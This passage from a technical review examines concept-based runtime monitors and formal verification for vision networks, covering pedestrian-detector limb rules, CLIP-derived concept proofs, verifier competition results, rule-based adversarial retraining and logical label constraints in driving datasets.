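Most of this information is in the strongest alarms, which F0.1 reflects because it gives more weight to precision. For Mask R-CNN, the best F0.1 is 0.49, against 0.28 for the always-on monitor. Roughly half of the strongest alarms were therefore correct, compared with 28% for random alarms. For EfficientDet D1, the figures are 0.90 and 0.59, the second based on the inferred share.

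EfficientDet's monitor also reached a precision of at least 0.95 at a recall of at least 0.1. With 58% of 2,693 images faulty, it would pick out about 157 faulty images with about eight false alarms. This is useful in the laboratory, where an engineer needs only a short list of images to study. It would give little protection on the road, since nine out of ten faulty images would pass without an alarm.

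### What fuzziness and calibration contributed

With the best threshold for each version, fuzzy logic made little difference. It raised the image-level AUC by 0.013 for Mask R-CNN and by about 0.02 for EfficientDet D1, and the best F1 by about 0.01 or less. Calibrating the concept models added at most 0.007 to the AUC. Schwalbe and colleagues report that fuzzy logic substantially improved F0.1. This is true for Mask R-CNN, where F0.1 rose from 0.421 with Boolean logic to as much as 0.492 with fuzzy logic, but for EfficientDet D1 the Boolean version was as good as any of the fuzzy ones.

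The gain is larger without threshold tuning. At the default threshold of 0.5, Łukasiewicz logic with calibration raised F1 from 0.146 to 0.295 for Mask R-CNN and from 0.421 to 0.592 for EfficientDet D1. This is useful because a car maker may have no labelled images from a new city for tuning the threshold.

All these untuned scores are below those of the always-on monitor, and the thinness of limbs may be why. Suppose the detector misses a person who is 100 pixels tall. In the training labels for the concept models, limbs are lines whose width is 5% of the person's height, here 5 pixels. A window over both legs contains at most about 2 · 5 · 33 = 330 leg pixels out of 1,089. Even if the "leg" model were perfect and fully confident, the average alarm value in the window would be at most about 0.30, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss the error. Real concept maps are blurrier, which spreads the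 alarm over more pixels but weakens it. In the study, the best threshold was far from 0.5 for every version.

### The reverse rule: a person has a body part

The same body parts can be used to check for false positives. If the detector reports a person, there should be a body part somewhere in the box. In product logic, a box with a confidence of 0.9 and a strongest body-part score of 0.8 gets an alarm value of 0.9 · (1 − 0.9 · 0.8) ≈ 0.25. If the strongest score is 0.05, the alarm value is about 0.86.

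Schwalbe and colleagues counted a box as a false positive if its confidence was above 0.5 and labelled people covered less than 20% of it. This applied to 1.6% of the boxes from Mask R-CNN and 0.03% of those from EfficientDet D1. Because these errors are so rare, a monitor that flags every box does badly even on F10. It would score 0.62 for Mask R-CNN and 0.03 for EfficientDet D1, while the reverse rule scored about 0.85 and 0.45 to 0.48. The reverse rule therefore clearly beats the always-on monitor, whereas the limb rule barely does.

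However, few of its alarms were correct. The best F1 for Mask R-CNN was 0.25, the score a detector check would get if its precision and recall were both 0.25. For EfficientDet D1, the best F1 was 0.12 with Boolean logic and 0.08 with fuzzy logic. The rule worked better on large boxes than on very small ones, where the fixed 33-pixel window does not fit.

The high AUC values, 0.93 for Mask R-CNN and up to 0.99 for EfficientDet D1, may be partly due to how false positives and alarm values are defined. A box with a confidence of 0.1 cannot count as a false positive, and its alarm value cannot exceed 0.1. If the evaluation included such boxes, their confidence would rank them correctly even without the concept models.

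In *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to driving data with a different tool, a small, separate concept bottleneck model. They trained it to classify each cropped box as a person or a car from parts such as head, arm, torso, leg and hand. The check raises an alarm if this model disagrees with the detector. It does not use the detector's activations, so it works with any detector.

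Without further training, the check found only 4% of the false "person" boxes of YOLOv5 on MS COCO, and 31% of its alarms were correct. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car, it found 1% of the false pedestrian boxes of the SqueezeDet detector. After Keser and colleagues retrained the classifier on SqueezeDet's own errors in 3,731 labelled frames, the check found 95% of the false pedestrian boxes, and 72% of its alarms were correct.

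The jump is less informative than it looks. The retrained classifier had learned directly what SqueezeDet's errors look like, and the paper does not test whether the classifier's "arm" and "leg" outputs still corresponded to arms and legs after retraining. The paper also doesn't report what share of the boxes were false. If 72% had been false, an alarm that flagged every box would have had the same precision and a recall of 1.

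Their hand inspection is more useful to someone who wants to use such a check. They looked at over 50 detections in MS COCO that had been counted as false but that the classifier had accepted as real objects. Most were due to missing or sloppy labels. Some of the errors counted in the 2022 study may well have the same cause, and a monitor that correctly raises no alarm on them is scored as having missed an error.

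### What turned up in the worst images

For the search for odd images, Schwalbe and colleagues ranked the test images by their average alarm value, ignoring pixels with practically none, and examined the worst ones by eye. They describe these patterns:

- Mask R-CNN sometimes draws too small a box around a person whom an object, or the person's own body, divides into separate parts. The box then covers one part and leaves a limb outside.
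- Mask R-CNN's features for people seem to overlap with those for animals and puppets.
- EfficientDet D1 misses people whose faces are only slightly hidden, whether by the viewing angle, by an object or by the edge of the image.

The first and last of these suggest a remedy, such as adding training images of people who appear cut in two by a post or railing. The animals and puppets are harder to interpret. A horse has legs but is not a person, so if the "leg" model responds to it and the detector correctly reports no person, the rule fails. The fault is then in the rule or in the examples used to train the "leg" model.

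Schwalbe and colleagues give no counts for these patterns and did not test them, for instance by covering faces in photographs and measuring how often EfficientDet D1 then fails. The patterns are hypotheses drawn from a sorted list, which is still a decent result for a rule that needs no labels on the test images.

Later evidence from driving points instead to the lower body. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared how often pedestrian detectors find people when particular joints are hidden and when they are visible. The average gap was 21.1% for hips, knees and ankles, 12.2% for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7% for the head. A pedestrian behind a parked car is a typical case of hidden lower joints. The detectors also missed people standing with their legs together, as at a crossing, more often than people in mid-stride.

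These results come from different detectors and images than the pattern in EfficientDet D1, so they don't contradict it. But they matter for the limb rule, because when a car hides the legs, the "leg" and "ankle" models have nothing to detect and the alarm depends on eyes, arms and wrists. The eye model was the best of the five on MS COCO, but photographs in that dataset often show people from close up, while the eyes of a pedestrian 30 metres away are smaller than a pixel or two.

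### Limits that the study itself names

Schwalbe and colleagues point out that the concept models and the rule limit how well the check works. The body-part maps will be wrong if training fails to converge, the examples are biased, or the detector does not represent the concept well enough. A breach of the rule is also not necessarily a detector error.

They also warn that a rule can carry its writer's assumptions about anatomy. If the system applies the reverse rule and deletes every "person" box without a visible arm or leg, it may delete the box around a wheelchair user under a blanket, who could then be hurt. The same rule would do less harm if it only raised an alarm.

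Other limits come from simplifications, such as filling a whole box with one confidence value. The fixed window does not adjust to how large a person appears, so body-part maps that extend past the edge of a correct box can still trigger a false alarm. Like any testing, the method also depends on its test images, which may not resemble real road scenes.

### Later tests on other detectors

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer detectors, on video or on driving data, although Schwalbe and colleagues asked for tests on further models and for rules that involve time. More recent monitors for driving mostly use other signals. *TRIM* (2026), for example, tracks activation statistics over time in detectors that use laser scans, and *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a network to predict missed people using a large pretrained model. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring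 under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) checks logical rules over time on real driving images, but without concept vectors.

*Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, by Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), comes closest to testing the limb rule itself. They replaced the concept models with a fully trained detector for eight body parts, including the torso, and raised an alarm if a detected part lay mostly outside every "person" box. They tested this on three detectors and 11,691 MS COCO images. As a control, they replaced the part detector with a second person detector and raised the alarm when it found someone the main detector had not.

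In another variant, a single network learned to recognize both people and body parts. The table gives the precision and recall for finding images with at least one missed person, using the usual IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Main detector | Images with a miss | Second person detector | Separate part detector | One joint network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 33.2% | 0.87 / 0.10 | 0.77 / 0.44 | 0.85 / 0.52 |
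| YOLOX-S | 27.6% | 0.85 / 0.20 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.45 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 33.4% | 0.87 / 0.03 | 0.79 / 0.42 | 0.81 / 0.52 |

The joint network makes its own misses, in 27% to 34% of the images, so its column is not strictly comparable with the others.

These monitors beat an always-on alarm, which the 2022 image alarm barely did. With the separate part detector, the F1 is 0.54 to 0.56, compared with 0.43 to 0.50 for the always-on alarm, and about four out of five alarms are correct instead of one in three. Part of the reason is that a part detector still responds to an arm or a foot when the whole figure is hard to recognise, whereas the control, a second person detector, tends to miss the same people as the first. So the rule "a body part belongs to a person" can find a useful share of a detector's misses, at least when the part detector is reliable.

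The reverse check was weak here too. If the system had discarded every detected person without a detected body part, it would have removed almost as many real people as false detections.

The comparison with the 2022 study by Schwaiger and colleagues is limited. They left out images with very small people, and their person detectors were trained on only 13,483 images and performed rather poorly on MS COCO, so the misses may have been easier to find than a better detector's. Their part detector is also a second full network that needs labelled parts and computing time on every image, whereas a concept model has a few hundred weights and reuses what the detector has already computed.

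Reusing the detector's features may limit the concept models. If the detector's hidden layers contain hardly any trace of a pedestrian, a concept model that reads them can find little, whereas a separate network starts from the pixels. The joint network is evidence against this explanation, since it shares its features between people and parts and still did at least as well as the separate one. Perhaps the 2022 concept models were just too weak, with an IoU of 0.14 to 0.34 for everything except eyes in Mask R-CNN. Telling these explanations apart would require running concept models and a part detector on the same detector, with the same images and the same definition of a miss.

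## Proving concept rules with the help of a vision-language model

All the results so far come from running a network on images and recording how often a rule holds, so they don't show what the network does on other images. A proof covers every input in a set, including inputs that no camera has recorded. An engineer defines the set mathematically, and a program called a verifier tries either to prove that the rule holds for the whole set or to find an input that breaks it.

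Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, checked four small networks that steer a simulated car. At many positions along a road, they rendered a clear camera image and a second one with fog, darkness or low sun, then checked the networks on every blend between the two. On one road, the calculation covered 133 positions, where driving through every combination of just ten fog strengths per position would take 10¹³³ runs. One network passed when they checked only the rendered conditions, but it steered worst at a strength in between.

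To prove a rule such as "if the network reports a truck, it has found wheels rather than ears", an engineer needs a set that contains trucks and a formula for "wheels", which are harder to write down than a blend of two images. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) obtains both by working with the activations of a late layer instead of pixels.

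### A concept vector from a sentence

A vision-language model learns from images paired with captions. The best known, CLIP, consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 512 entries in the version Mangal and colleagues used. Training brings the embeddings of an image and its caption closer in direction and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

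CLIP can therefore sort images into classes it never trained on. A user writes a caption for each class, such as "an image of a truck", and picks the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding.

Mangal and colleagues put a word such as "metallic" into dozens of sentence templates, including "a photo containing a metallic object" and "a sketch of a metallic", and averaged the text embeddings to get the concept vector. Unlike concept models, this method needs no labelled images.

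The vector belongs to CLIP's space, however, and the network under test has its own. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) showed that a simple map can often connect the two. If a(x) is the network's list of activations for an image x and g(x) is CLIP's embedding of the same image, the map is M · a(x) + d, and training chooses the matrix M and the offset d to minimise the average of

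‖M · a(x) + d − g(x)‖²

over many images, again without concept labels. The fit is worse when the network's layer has fewer dimensions than CLIP's. That would apply to the detector layer with 256 channels in the earlier example.

### Rules that compare two concepts

Mangal and colleagues write their rules in a small language called Conspec. It has two basic statements, which "and", "or" and "not" can combine. The first is predict(c), which is true if the network assigns the image to class c. The second, written wheels > ears, is true if the mapped activations are more similar to the "wheels" vector than to the "ears" vector. The truck rule becomes

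predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

Both statements are either true or false, so no fuzzy logic is involved. The comparison also avoids the calibration problem, because it needs no threshold above which "wheels" counts as present. But wheels > ears can be true of an image that contains neither, so it is a weaker statement than "there are wheels". The only way to state in Conspec that a concept is present is to say that it is stronger than every other concept on a list.

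The direction of a rule also determines which errors it can catch. The truck rule has the same form as "a person has a body part", which is used to find wrong reports. The limb rule puts the network's output after "then", the form needed to catch a missed pedestrian. Mangal and colleagues note that a solver can also handle rules like the limb rule, but they report proofs only for rules that start from the network's prediction.

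### Turning the rule into linear constraints

Their test network was ResNet18, an image classifier. Its earlier layers, which they call the encoder, reduce an image to 512 activations. The last layer, the head, calculates one score per class as a weighted sum of these plus an offset. Since the map and the comparison use only these 512 numbers, the proof can ignore the encoder and search for activations w₁ to w₅₁₂ that break the rule. Such activations must meet four conditions:

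1. They lie in the chosen region: lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i.

2. The network reports a truck, so for each of the other classes k, Σᵢ (A_truck,i − A_k,i) · wᵢ + b_truck − b_k ≥ 0. Here A and b are the weights and offsets of the last layer.

3. The vector z is their image in CLIP's space: z = M · w + d.

4. Ears beat wheels by some margin ε: z · q_ears > z · q_wheels + ε, where both concept vectors q have length 1.

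Cosine similarity divides by the length of z, which is not linear, but the same length appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. All four conditions are then linear, so a standard solver can look for the largest possible ε within seconds. If no w meets the conditions with a positive ε, the rule holds at every point of the region.

With only two activations, one can do this by hand. Suppose w₁ lies between 1 and 3 and w₂ between 0 and 2, the network reports a truck when w₁ ≥ w₂, and the lead of wheels over ears is w₁ − 0.5w₂ − 0.4. At (1, 2) the lead is −0.4, but the network does not report a truck there, so the rule does not apply. The lead is linear, so its lowest value in the area where the network does report a truck is at a corner. That corner is (1, 1), where the lead is 0.1, so the rule holds at every point. If w₁ could be as low as 0.5, the point (0.5, 0.5) would be a counterexample,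 with a lead of −0.15.

### Which rules held

Mangal and colleagues used RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes such as truck, ship, cat and frog. Annotators had marked 18 attributes on them, including "wheels", "ears", "metallic" and "hairy". ResNet18 classified 96.73% of the test images correctly, and CLIP 98.79%. On test images, the map from ResNet18 to CLIP had an R² of 0.786, so it reproduced about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings.

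The researchers counted a concept as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant concepts and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 rules, each ranking a relevant concept above an irrelevant one. The ten classes together have 522 rules. The researchers tried to prove only those that held on more than 95% of the training images.

For the region, they drew a box around observed activations, from the lowest to the highest value of each. They did this in three ways:

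| Images that define the box | Result |
|---|---|
| All images that the network assigns to the class | Largest violations |
| Only those it assigns correctly | Smaller violations for every rule |
| Groups with similar activation patterns (11 boxes for trucks, 10 for cars) | Smaller again, with different rules holding in different boxes |

Only three of the small boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, satisfied every rule. Each contained a single point, so proving the rules there amounted to testing one image. In the large truck boxes, the rule "rectangular beats patterned" came closest to holding, while "wheels beat coloured eyes" failed by a wide margin.

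Mangal and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP itself, with boxes centred on the average embedding of a class. The solver found a counterexample for every rule, even when the box extended only a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction.

Many of these counterexamples may not correspond to any photograph. If two activations always rise and fall together, the real points lie along a diagonal, but the box also contains the two empty corners where one is high and the other low. With 512 activations, nearly all of the box is empty. The researchers attribute many violations to such noise and call the choice of region an open problem. The solver accepts any linear constraint, so limits on the sums and differences of activations could also be added to exclude some empty corners.

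The boxes are also too small to cover every new photograph. The largest are drawn around about 2,100 training images per class. For any one activation, a new photograph from the same source has at most a 2 in 2,101 chance of falling outside the observed range. Over 512 activations, that gives an average of up to 0.49 out-of-range activations per photograph, and a single one puts the photograph outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Up to half of all new truck photographs could therefore lie outside the truck box. With a box drawn around 200 photographs, a new one could have five activations out of range on average. Shrinking the box makes the rules hold, but the proof then covers fewer trucks.

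For classifiers that use CLIP directly, a one-dimensional region avoids the empty corners. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) move an image's embedding along a path between two descriptions and calculate exactly where the predicted class changes. For a photograph of gyoza, the path ran towards "triangular gyoza", and the prediction stayed "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way before changing to "samosa". The result covers every point on the path, but the embedding of a real triangular gyoza might not lie on it.

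### What the proof takes on trust

Mangal and colleagues state that their proofs are sound only relative to the map and CLIP's concept vectors. If the "wheels" vector responds to roads instead, the solver proves a rule about roads.

They also show photographs on which ResNet18 and CLIP differ. In one, CLIP correctly recognised a plane, but ResNet18 classified it as a ship. When they sent ResNet18's activations through the map and applied CLIP's classifier, the result was still "ship". The map may have distorted the activations, or the activations may have lacked the information that distinguishes this plane from a ship, in which case the map accurately preserved ResNet18's mistake. An R² of 0.786 is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

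They reply that the two spaces don't need to match exactly, because researchers can test the mapped concepts directly. For each rule, they measured how often it held on test images of the class. For trucks and cars, the rates were mostly high, with or without the map, except for rules about "text". They also advise against trying to prove rules about concepts that CLIP represents poorly.

This is a reasonable test of whether the concepts behave sensibly, but it cannot show that the network has learned to detect wheels. Suppose a network's activations encoded only which of the ten classes it had predicted. The best map would send every image classified as a truck to the average CLIP embedding of truck photographs, which is presumably closer to "wheels" than to "ears". The truck rule would then hold for all of these images, and the statistical test would also come out well, although the network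 does not represent wheels. RIVAL10's annotators marked attributes on each image, so a stricter test could check whether the "wheels" score falls on trucks whose wheels are hidden.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a prediction depends on a concept. It maps the network's activations into CLIP's space, removes one or more concepts, and maps the result back for the last layer. For one set of correctly classified ships, keeping "harbour" while erasing all other listed concepts preserved the answer for some images. For deer, keeping "forest" was enough. Both concepts describe the surroundings, a kind of shortcut that a rule about wheels and ears would not reveal. Erasure removes only the listed concepts, though, so other information in the activations may also have supported the answer.

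Their study also corrects a weakness in text-derived concepts. CLIP's text and image embeddings occupy separate parts of the space, so even a perfect caption's embedding is some distance from its image's. They subtract the average text embedding from the text embeddings and the average image embedding from the image embeddings before comparing the two.

### Heatmaps for finding faults

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) computed statistics on the same comparisons instead of proving them, again with ResNet18, CLIP and RIVAL10. For a set of images, they draw an 18-by-18 heatmap in which each cell gives the share of images where the row's concept scores higher than the column's. A second heatmap, for misclassified images, can show which comparisons change when the network is wrong.

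ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, of which CLIP classified 145 correctly. For these 145, the researchers sent ResNet18's activations through the map and applied CLIP's classifier to the result. They attributed the error to ResNet18's encoder if the answer was still wrong and to its head if the answer was right. This gave 61 encoder errors and 84 head errors, or about 40% and 60%.

The method was tested by deliberately damaging the network. With random weights in the encoder, it attributed the fault to the encoder 4,271 times and to the head 405 times. With random weights in the head, it attributed the fault to the encoder 101 times and to the head 4,571 times. But when only one block of layers inside the encoder was damaged, it wrongly attributed the fault to the head in 72% of cases. The method seems to locate large faults more reliably than small ones.

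They also altered every test image by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps per pixel, choosing the changes to mislead the network. Its accuracy fell to zero, and the method attributed 93% of the errors to the encoder. A high share is expected, because the attack left the head unchanged and could only work by changing the activations that reached it.

Among encoder errors on truck images, the rules that changed most involved "wheels" and "text". This suggests that an engineer might collect more photographs of trucks with visible wheels and lettering, though the finding comes from only eight images.

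### Heatmaps as a monitor

At run time, Hu and colleagues calculate all 324 comparisons for a single image and measure whether the pattern overlaps more with the heatmap for correct behaviour or with the one for errors. This requires only ResNet18 and the small map, since CLIP itself would be too slow to run beside it. They summarise the result as about 80% detection accuracy for both manipulated and misclassified images. The figures for all classes together are less even:

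| Images to detect | Share detected | Share of good images left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated, method FGSM | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| Manipulated, method FAB | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| Manipulated, method PGD | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| Manipulated, mixture of methods | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| Manipulated, weaker version of PGD | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Misclassified without manipulation | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The 9.7% rate matters little because the network still classified 96.3% of those images correctly. The other rates for manipulated images are respectable, but the error heatmaps came from the same kinds of attack that the monitor had to detect.

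The last row is the one that matters for ordinary driving. Its total detection rate is lower than any of the single-class rates, which range from 50% to 100%. Pooling the classes could not give that result, so the total must come from a different calculation, which the paper does not explain. The evaluation had about 41 misclassified images, only about four per class. Most alarms would be false whichever rates are used. Using the total row, the monitor would catch about 7 of the 41 errors and raise about 59 false alarms on the 1,209 correctly classified images. Using the average of the class rates, it would catch about 30 errors and raise over 300 false alarms.

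Relying on CLIP is also a problem for cars because they drive through changing light, for example at dusk or in tunnels. Hu and colleagues found that their version of CLIP kept only 14.8% accuracy under natural changes such as brightness. In those conditions, CLIP, which supplies the meaning of the concepts, may fail before the network it is supposed to check.

*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) outlines a plan to extend this work to rules about time. In its example, a NASA rover must eventually reach a traffic cone once it is on a path. CLIP scores each camera image for "on path" and "cone", a threshold turns the scores into true or false, and a small automaton tracks the sequence. The paper presents a research idea with one worked example and no measured error rates.

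### How large a network verifiers can handle

The proofs of Mangal and colleagues cover only ResNet18's last layer, which has 5,130 of its roughly 11 million parameters. They don't establish which photographs produce activations inside the box. To establish that, a verifier would have to start from the pixels and reason about the whole network.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner of this annual competition for such tools, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108.

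The largest network was VGG16, with 138 million parameters, but it appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. The more typical image classifiers had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and took images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. The vision transformers had under 80,000 parameters. Size is not the only obstacle. On six image classifiers that researchers had trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. On the hardest of the six networks, it failed to settle 14%.

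Two problem sets resemble perception tasks in a car. One has three traffic-sign classifiers with about 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. The other has a reduced version of the object detector YOLO, and the task is to determine whether at least one box still finds the object after any small change to the pixels. Proving this rules out missed detections on all such nearby images. The images measure 52 by 52 pixels, about one sixtieth as many pixels as in the 400 by 400 images that Mask R-CNN received in the pedestrian study.

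These tools could in principle also prove the limb rule. A linear concept model is one more layer, so a verifier could treat "leg" as an additional output and search for an image near a given photograph in which the leg score is high and the person score is low. None of the problem descriptions in the competition report includes such a rule. The proof would not need CLIP or a map, but it would still depend on the "leg" model detecting legs. It would also cover only tiny pixel changes to existing photographs. As Ghalan and colleagues point out, a set of pixel changes large enough to include a night-time version of a scene also includes images that no camera could produce.

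## Attacking concept rules and training networks to obey them

When a network is too large for a verifier, engineers can search for images that break a rule. Any they find are concrete failures to study and can also be used as training data. Finding none proves little, because a better search might have succeeded. Some researchers skip the search and train the network on the rules directly. Both kinds of training can improve a network, but they can also make the rule less reliable as a test.

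### Attacking the output and attacking a rule

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Suppose a network correctly classifies a photograph as a stop sign. The attacker calculates how the network's confidence in that label would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the confidence. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeats this several times and pulls back any pixel that has moved beyond a fixed limit.

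In an October 2025 workshop paper, Dankworth and colleagues applied this search to a rule instead. For "red and octagonal implies stop sign", the search looks for an image that the concept models still classify as red and octagonal but the network no longer classifies as a stop sign.

Fuzzy logic gives the search a direction. A Boolean rule stays true while the confidences drift and then flips at a threshold, so its value gives no hint about which pixels to change. The fuzzy value moves as soon as the deciding confidence does. With the strong Gödel implication, the rule's value is

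max(1 − min(red, octagonal), stop sign)

With confidences of 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.7 for stop sign, the rule's value is 0.7, and the search starts by lowering the "stop sign" confidence. Once that falls below 0.2, the first term determines the value, so the search must also raise "octagonal" to lower the value further. When the confidences reach 0.9, 0.95 and 0.1, the value is 0.1 and the rule is almost completely violated. Existing attack software can run this search without modification, because the rule's value takes the place of the class confidence.

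Any output that breaks this rule lacks "stop sign", so it would also count as a success for an ordinary attack. But an ordinary attack may succeed without breaking the rule. If it removes "stop sign" by first suppressing redness in an early layer, the rule's condition is false and the rule holds. Dankworth and colleagues use this argument to prove that adding a condition never enlarges the set of outputs that count as a success.

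However, a smaller set of successful outputs does not make an attack easier, since the attacker can still change the same pixels by the same amounts but has fewer ways to succeed. The proof also covers only one rule. With several rules, breaking any one is enough, so each added rule can increase the set of outputs that count as success.

An attack on the opposite rule, "not octagonal implies not stop sign", can produce an image that the network still correctly classifies as a stop sign but on which the "octagonal" model no longer responds. An ordinary attack would not search for this image because the classification is unchanged. If the changes to the image are small, a person still sees eight sides, so the error is in the concept model or the layer it takes as input. The unchanged classification also suggests that the network does not depend on the signal that the concept model detects.

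### Retraining on images that break the rules

Adversarial retraining adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. In the full paper of 2026, Dankworth and colleagues tested it on three small convolutional networks (LeNet-5, M3 and ResNet-8), on VGG-16, and on a small vision transformer. They used images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs). They made a third data set by adding a shortcut to the traffic sign images: a coloured patch of 5 by 5 pixels at a fixed place on the left, with a different colour for each class.

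The concept models for signs were trained on 7,227 generated images, each combining a random shape, colour and symbol. Some showed signs that don't exist, such as a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. These combinations help the models learn to recognise an octagonal shape separately from the word STOP.

Each network then went through three kinds of retraining, with one attacked image for every clean one. The first used PGD, the second used the rule attack, and the third was a control that reversed the rule attack, changing images so that they obeyed the rules better. If the benefit came only from training on disturbed images, the control should do as well as the rule attack. Each result is an average over five runs.

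The table gives the F1 scores on the original test data for networks that had first trained on signs with patches.

| Network | Before retraining | PGD | Rule attack | Reversed rule attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |

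The vision transformer's initial result of 0.132 implies that the test images had no patches, since a network that relies on the patches would do well on images that have them. Retraining fixed this whichever attack supplied the images, and even the control raised the result to 0.925. The rule attack gave a result 0.013 higher than PGD, which is more than the standard deviation between runs of about 0.008. For ResNet-8, the gain of 0.020 is well within the standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05.

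In the table, nearly all of the repair comes from training on disturbed images, perhaps because any attack also recolours the patch. The rules add about one point in the clearest case, a more modest gain than Dankworth and colleagues suggest when they call the improvement on the larger models significant. They note that ordinary attacks can remove a shortcut this small, and leave open whether the rules would help more with a realistic one.

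Standard retraining made the networks more resistant to attacks. On PGD images, networks retrained with PGD scored higher than those retrained with the rule attack in all fifteen combinations of network and data set. For the vision transformer on ordinary signs, the F1 was 0.87 with PGD retraining and 0.69 with rule-attack retraining. This comparison favours PGD, because those networks had trained on the same kind of attack. But on the same signs, even retraining with the reversed attack gave M3 a higher score than retraining with the rule attack, 0.85 against 0.79.

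The rule-based versions were also less reliable to train. VGG-16 had an F1 of 0.992 on the digits before retraining and 0.986 after retraining with PGD. With the rule attack, several runs failed to converge, and the average F1 fell to 0.913 with a standard deviation of 0.253.

All of these attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, a limit that Dankworth and colleagues chose using the digits and kept for the signs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this is nearly a third of the brightness range and about ten times the limit of 8 brightness steps in the attack on ResNet18 described earlier. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about changes too small to see.

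### A network with a shortcut can still obey the rules

Dankworth and colleagues also measured rule compliance, the share of rules that hold, averaged over all images. The figures for the vision transformer show how little this can mean:

| Training of the vision transformer | F1 | Rule compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signs | 0.917 | 0.827 |
| Signs with planted patches | 0.132 | 0.869 |
| Signs with planted patches, then retraining with the rule attack | 0.939 | 0.830 |

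The network that had learned the patches obeyed the rules better than the one that had learned the signs, and removing its shortcut lowered its compliance. Dankworth and colleagues therefore do not use compliance as their main measure. They explain that a network trivially satisfies a rule if it never detects the features in the rule's condition, and conclude that the field needs new measures of whether a network's reasoning is correct.

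The scoring method adds to the problem. GTSRB has 43 classes, but the rules cover only eight, each in the form "a sign is a stop sign if and only if it is octagonal, red and has the word STOP". If the concept models work perfectly but the network mistakes a stop sign for a class without a rule, only the stop-sign rule fails, and compliance on that image is still 7/8, or 0.875. If the network confuses two classes that have no rule, all eight rules can still hold.

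Some rules are also wrong as written. One states that a sign is a no-entry sign if and only if it is round and white with a red border. A speed-limit sign has the same shape and colours, so every correctly recognised speed-limit sign breaks the rule. Among the digit rules, one requires an eight to contain a crossing, and another allows crossings only in fours and sevens. A flawless network would therefore score below 1, and training a network to raise its score would partly teach it mistakes.

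### Rules between a detector's own labels

Rules are easier to test when every term in them is already an output of the network. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, wrote 243 such rules for a set of 22 driving videos. Each bounding box can have several of 41 labels for the type of road user, its action and its location. Of the rules, 214 forbid a pair of labels from appearing together, such as red and green on the same traffic light. Others link actions to road users, for instance by requiring that anything crossing the road be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Only about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations satisfy all 243 rules.

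They kept a rule only if the human labels for the entire data set satisfied it. This step would have exposed the faulty rule about no-entry signs. It also removed a sensible rule, that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because a few labels were wrong.

Six video detectors broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions, whatever the confidence threshold. Predictions broke about two rules on average. A box with no label above the threshold breaks exactly two, because the rules require every box to have a type of road user and every box except a traffic light to have a location. Much of the 90% could therefore come from boxes without a confident label. But all six detectors also produced real contradictions, sometimes labelling a traffic light both red and green.

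Giunchiglia and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add a penalty to the training loss:

α · Σ (1 − truth value of the rule)

The sum runs over all rules, fuzzy logic supplies the truth values, and α sets the weight of the rules relative to the labels. The second remedy leaves the network unchanged and replaces any forbidden combination of labels in its output with the nearest permitted one. Finding that combination is computationally hard in general, but a standard solver took about a millisecond for these rules.

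The table gives the results for the best of the six detectors. The score is the mean average precision, which averages precision over levels of recall and all labels, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Change to the detector | Score | Output always obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.78 | No |
| Penalty in training, Łukasiewicz logic | 31.78 | No |
| Correction that changes as few labels as possible | 30.56 | Yes |
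| Correction that prefers to change unreliable labels | 30.78 | Yes |
| Penalty and the second correction | 31.81 | Yes |

The penalty slightly raised the score of most detectors, but it never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. Only the correction did that, and although corrected predictions always obey the rules, they can still be wrong. If a detector reports a light as both red and green, the correction removes one colour, possibly the right one.

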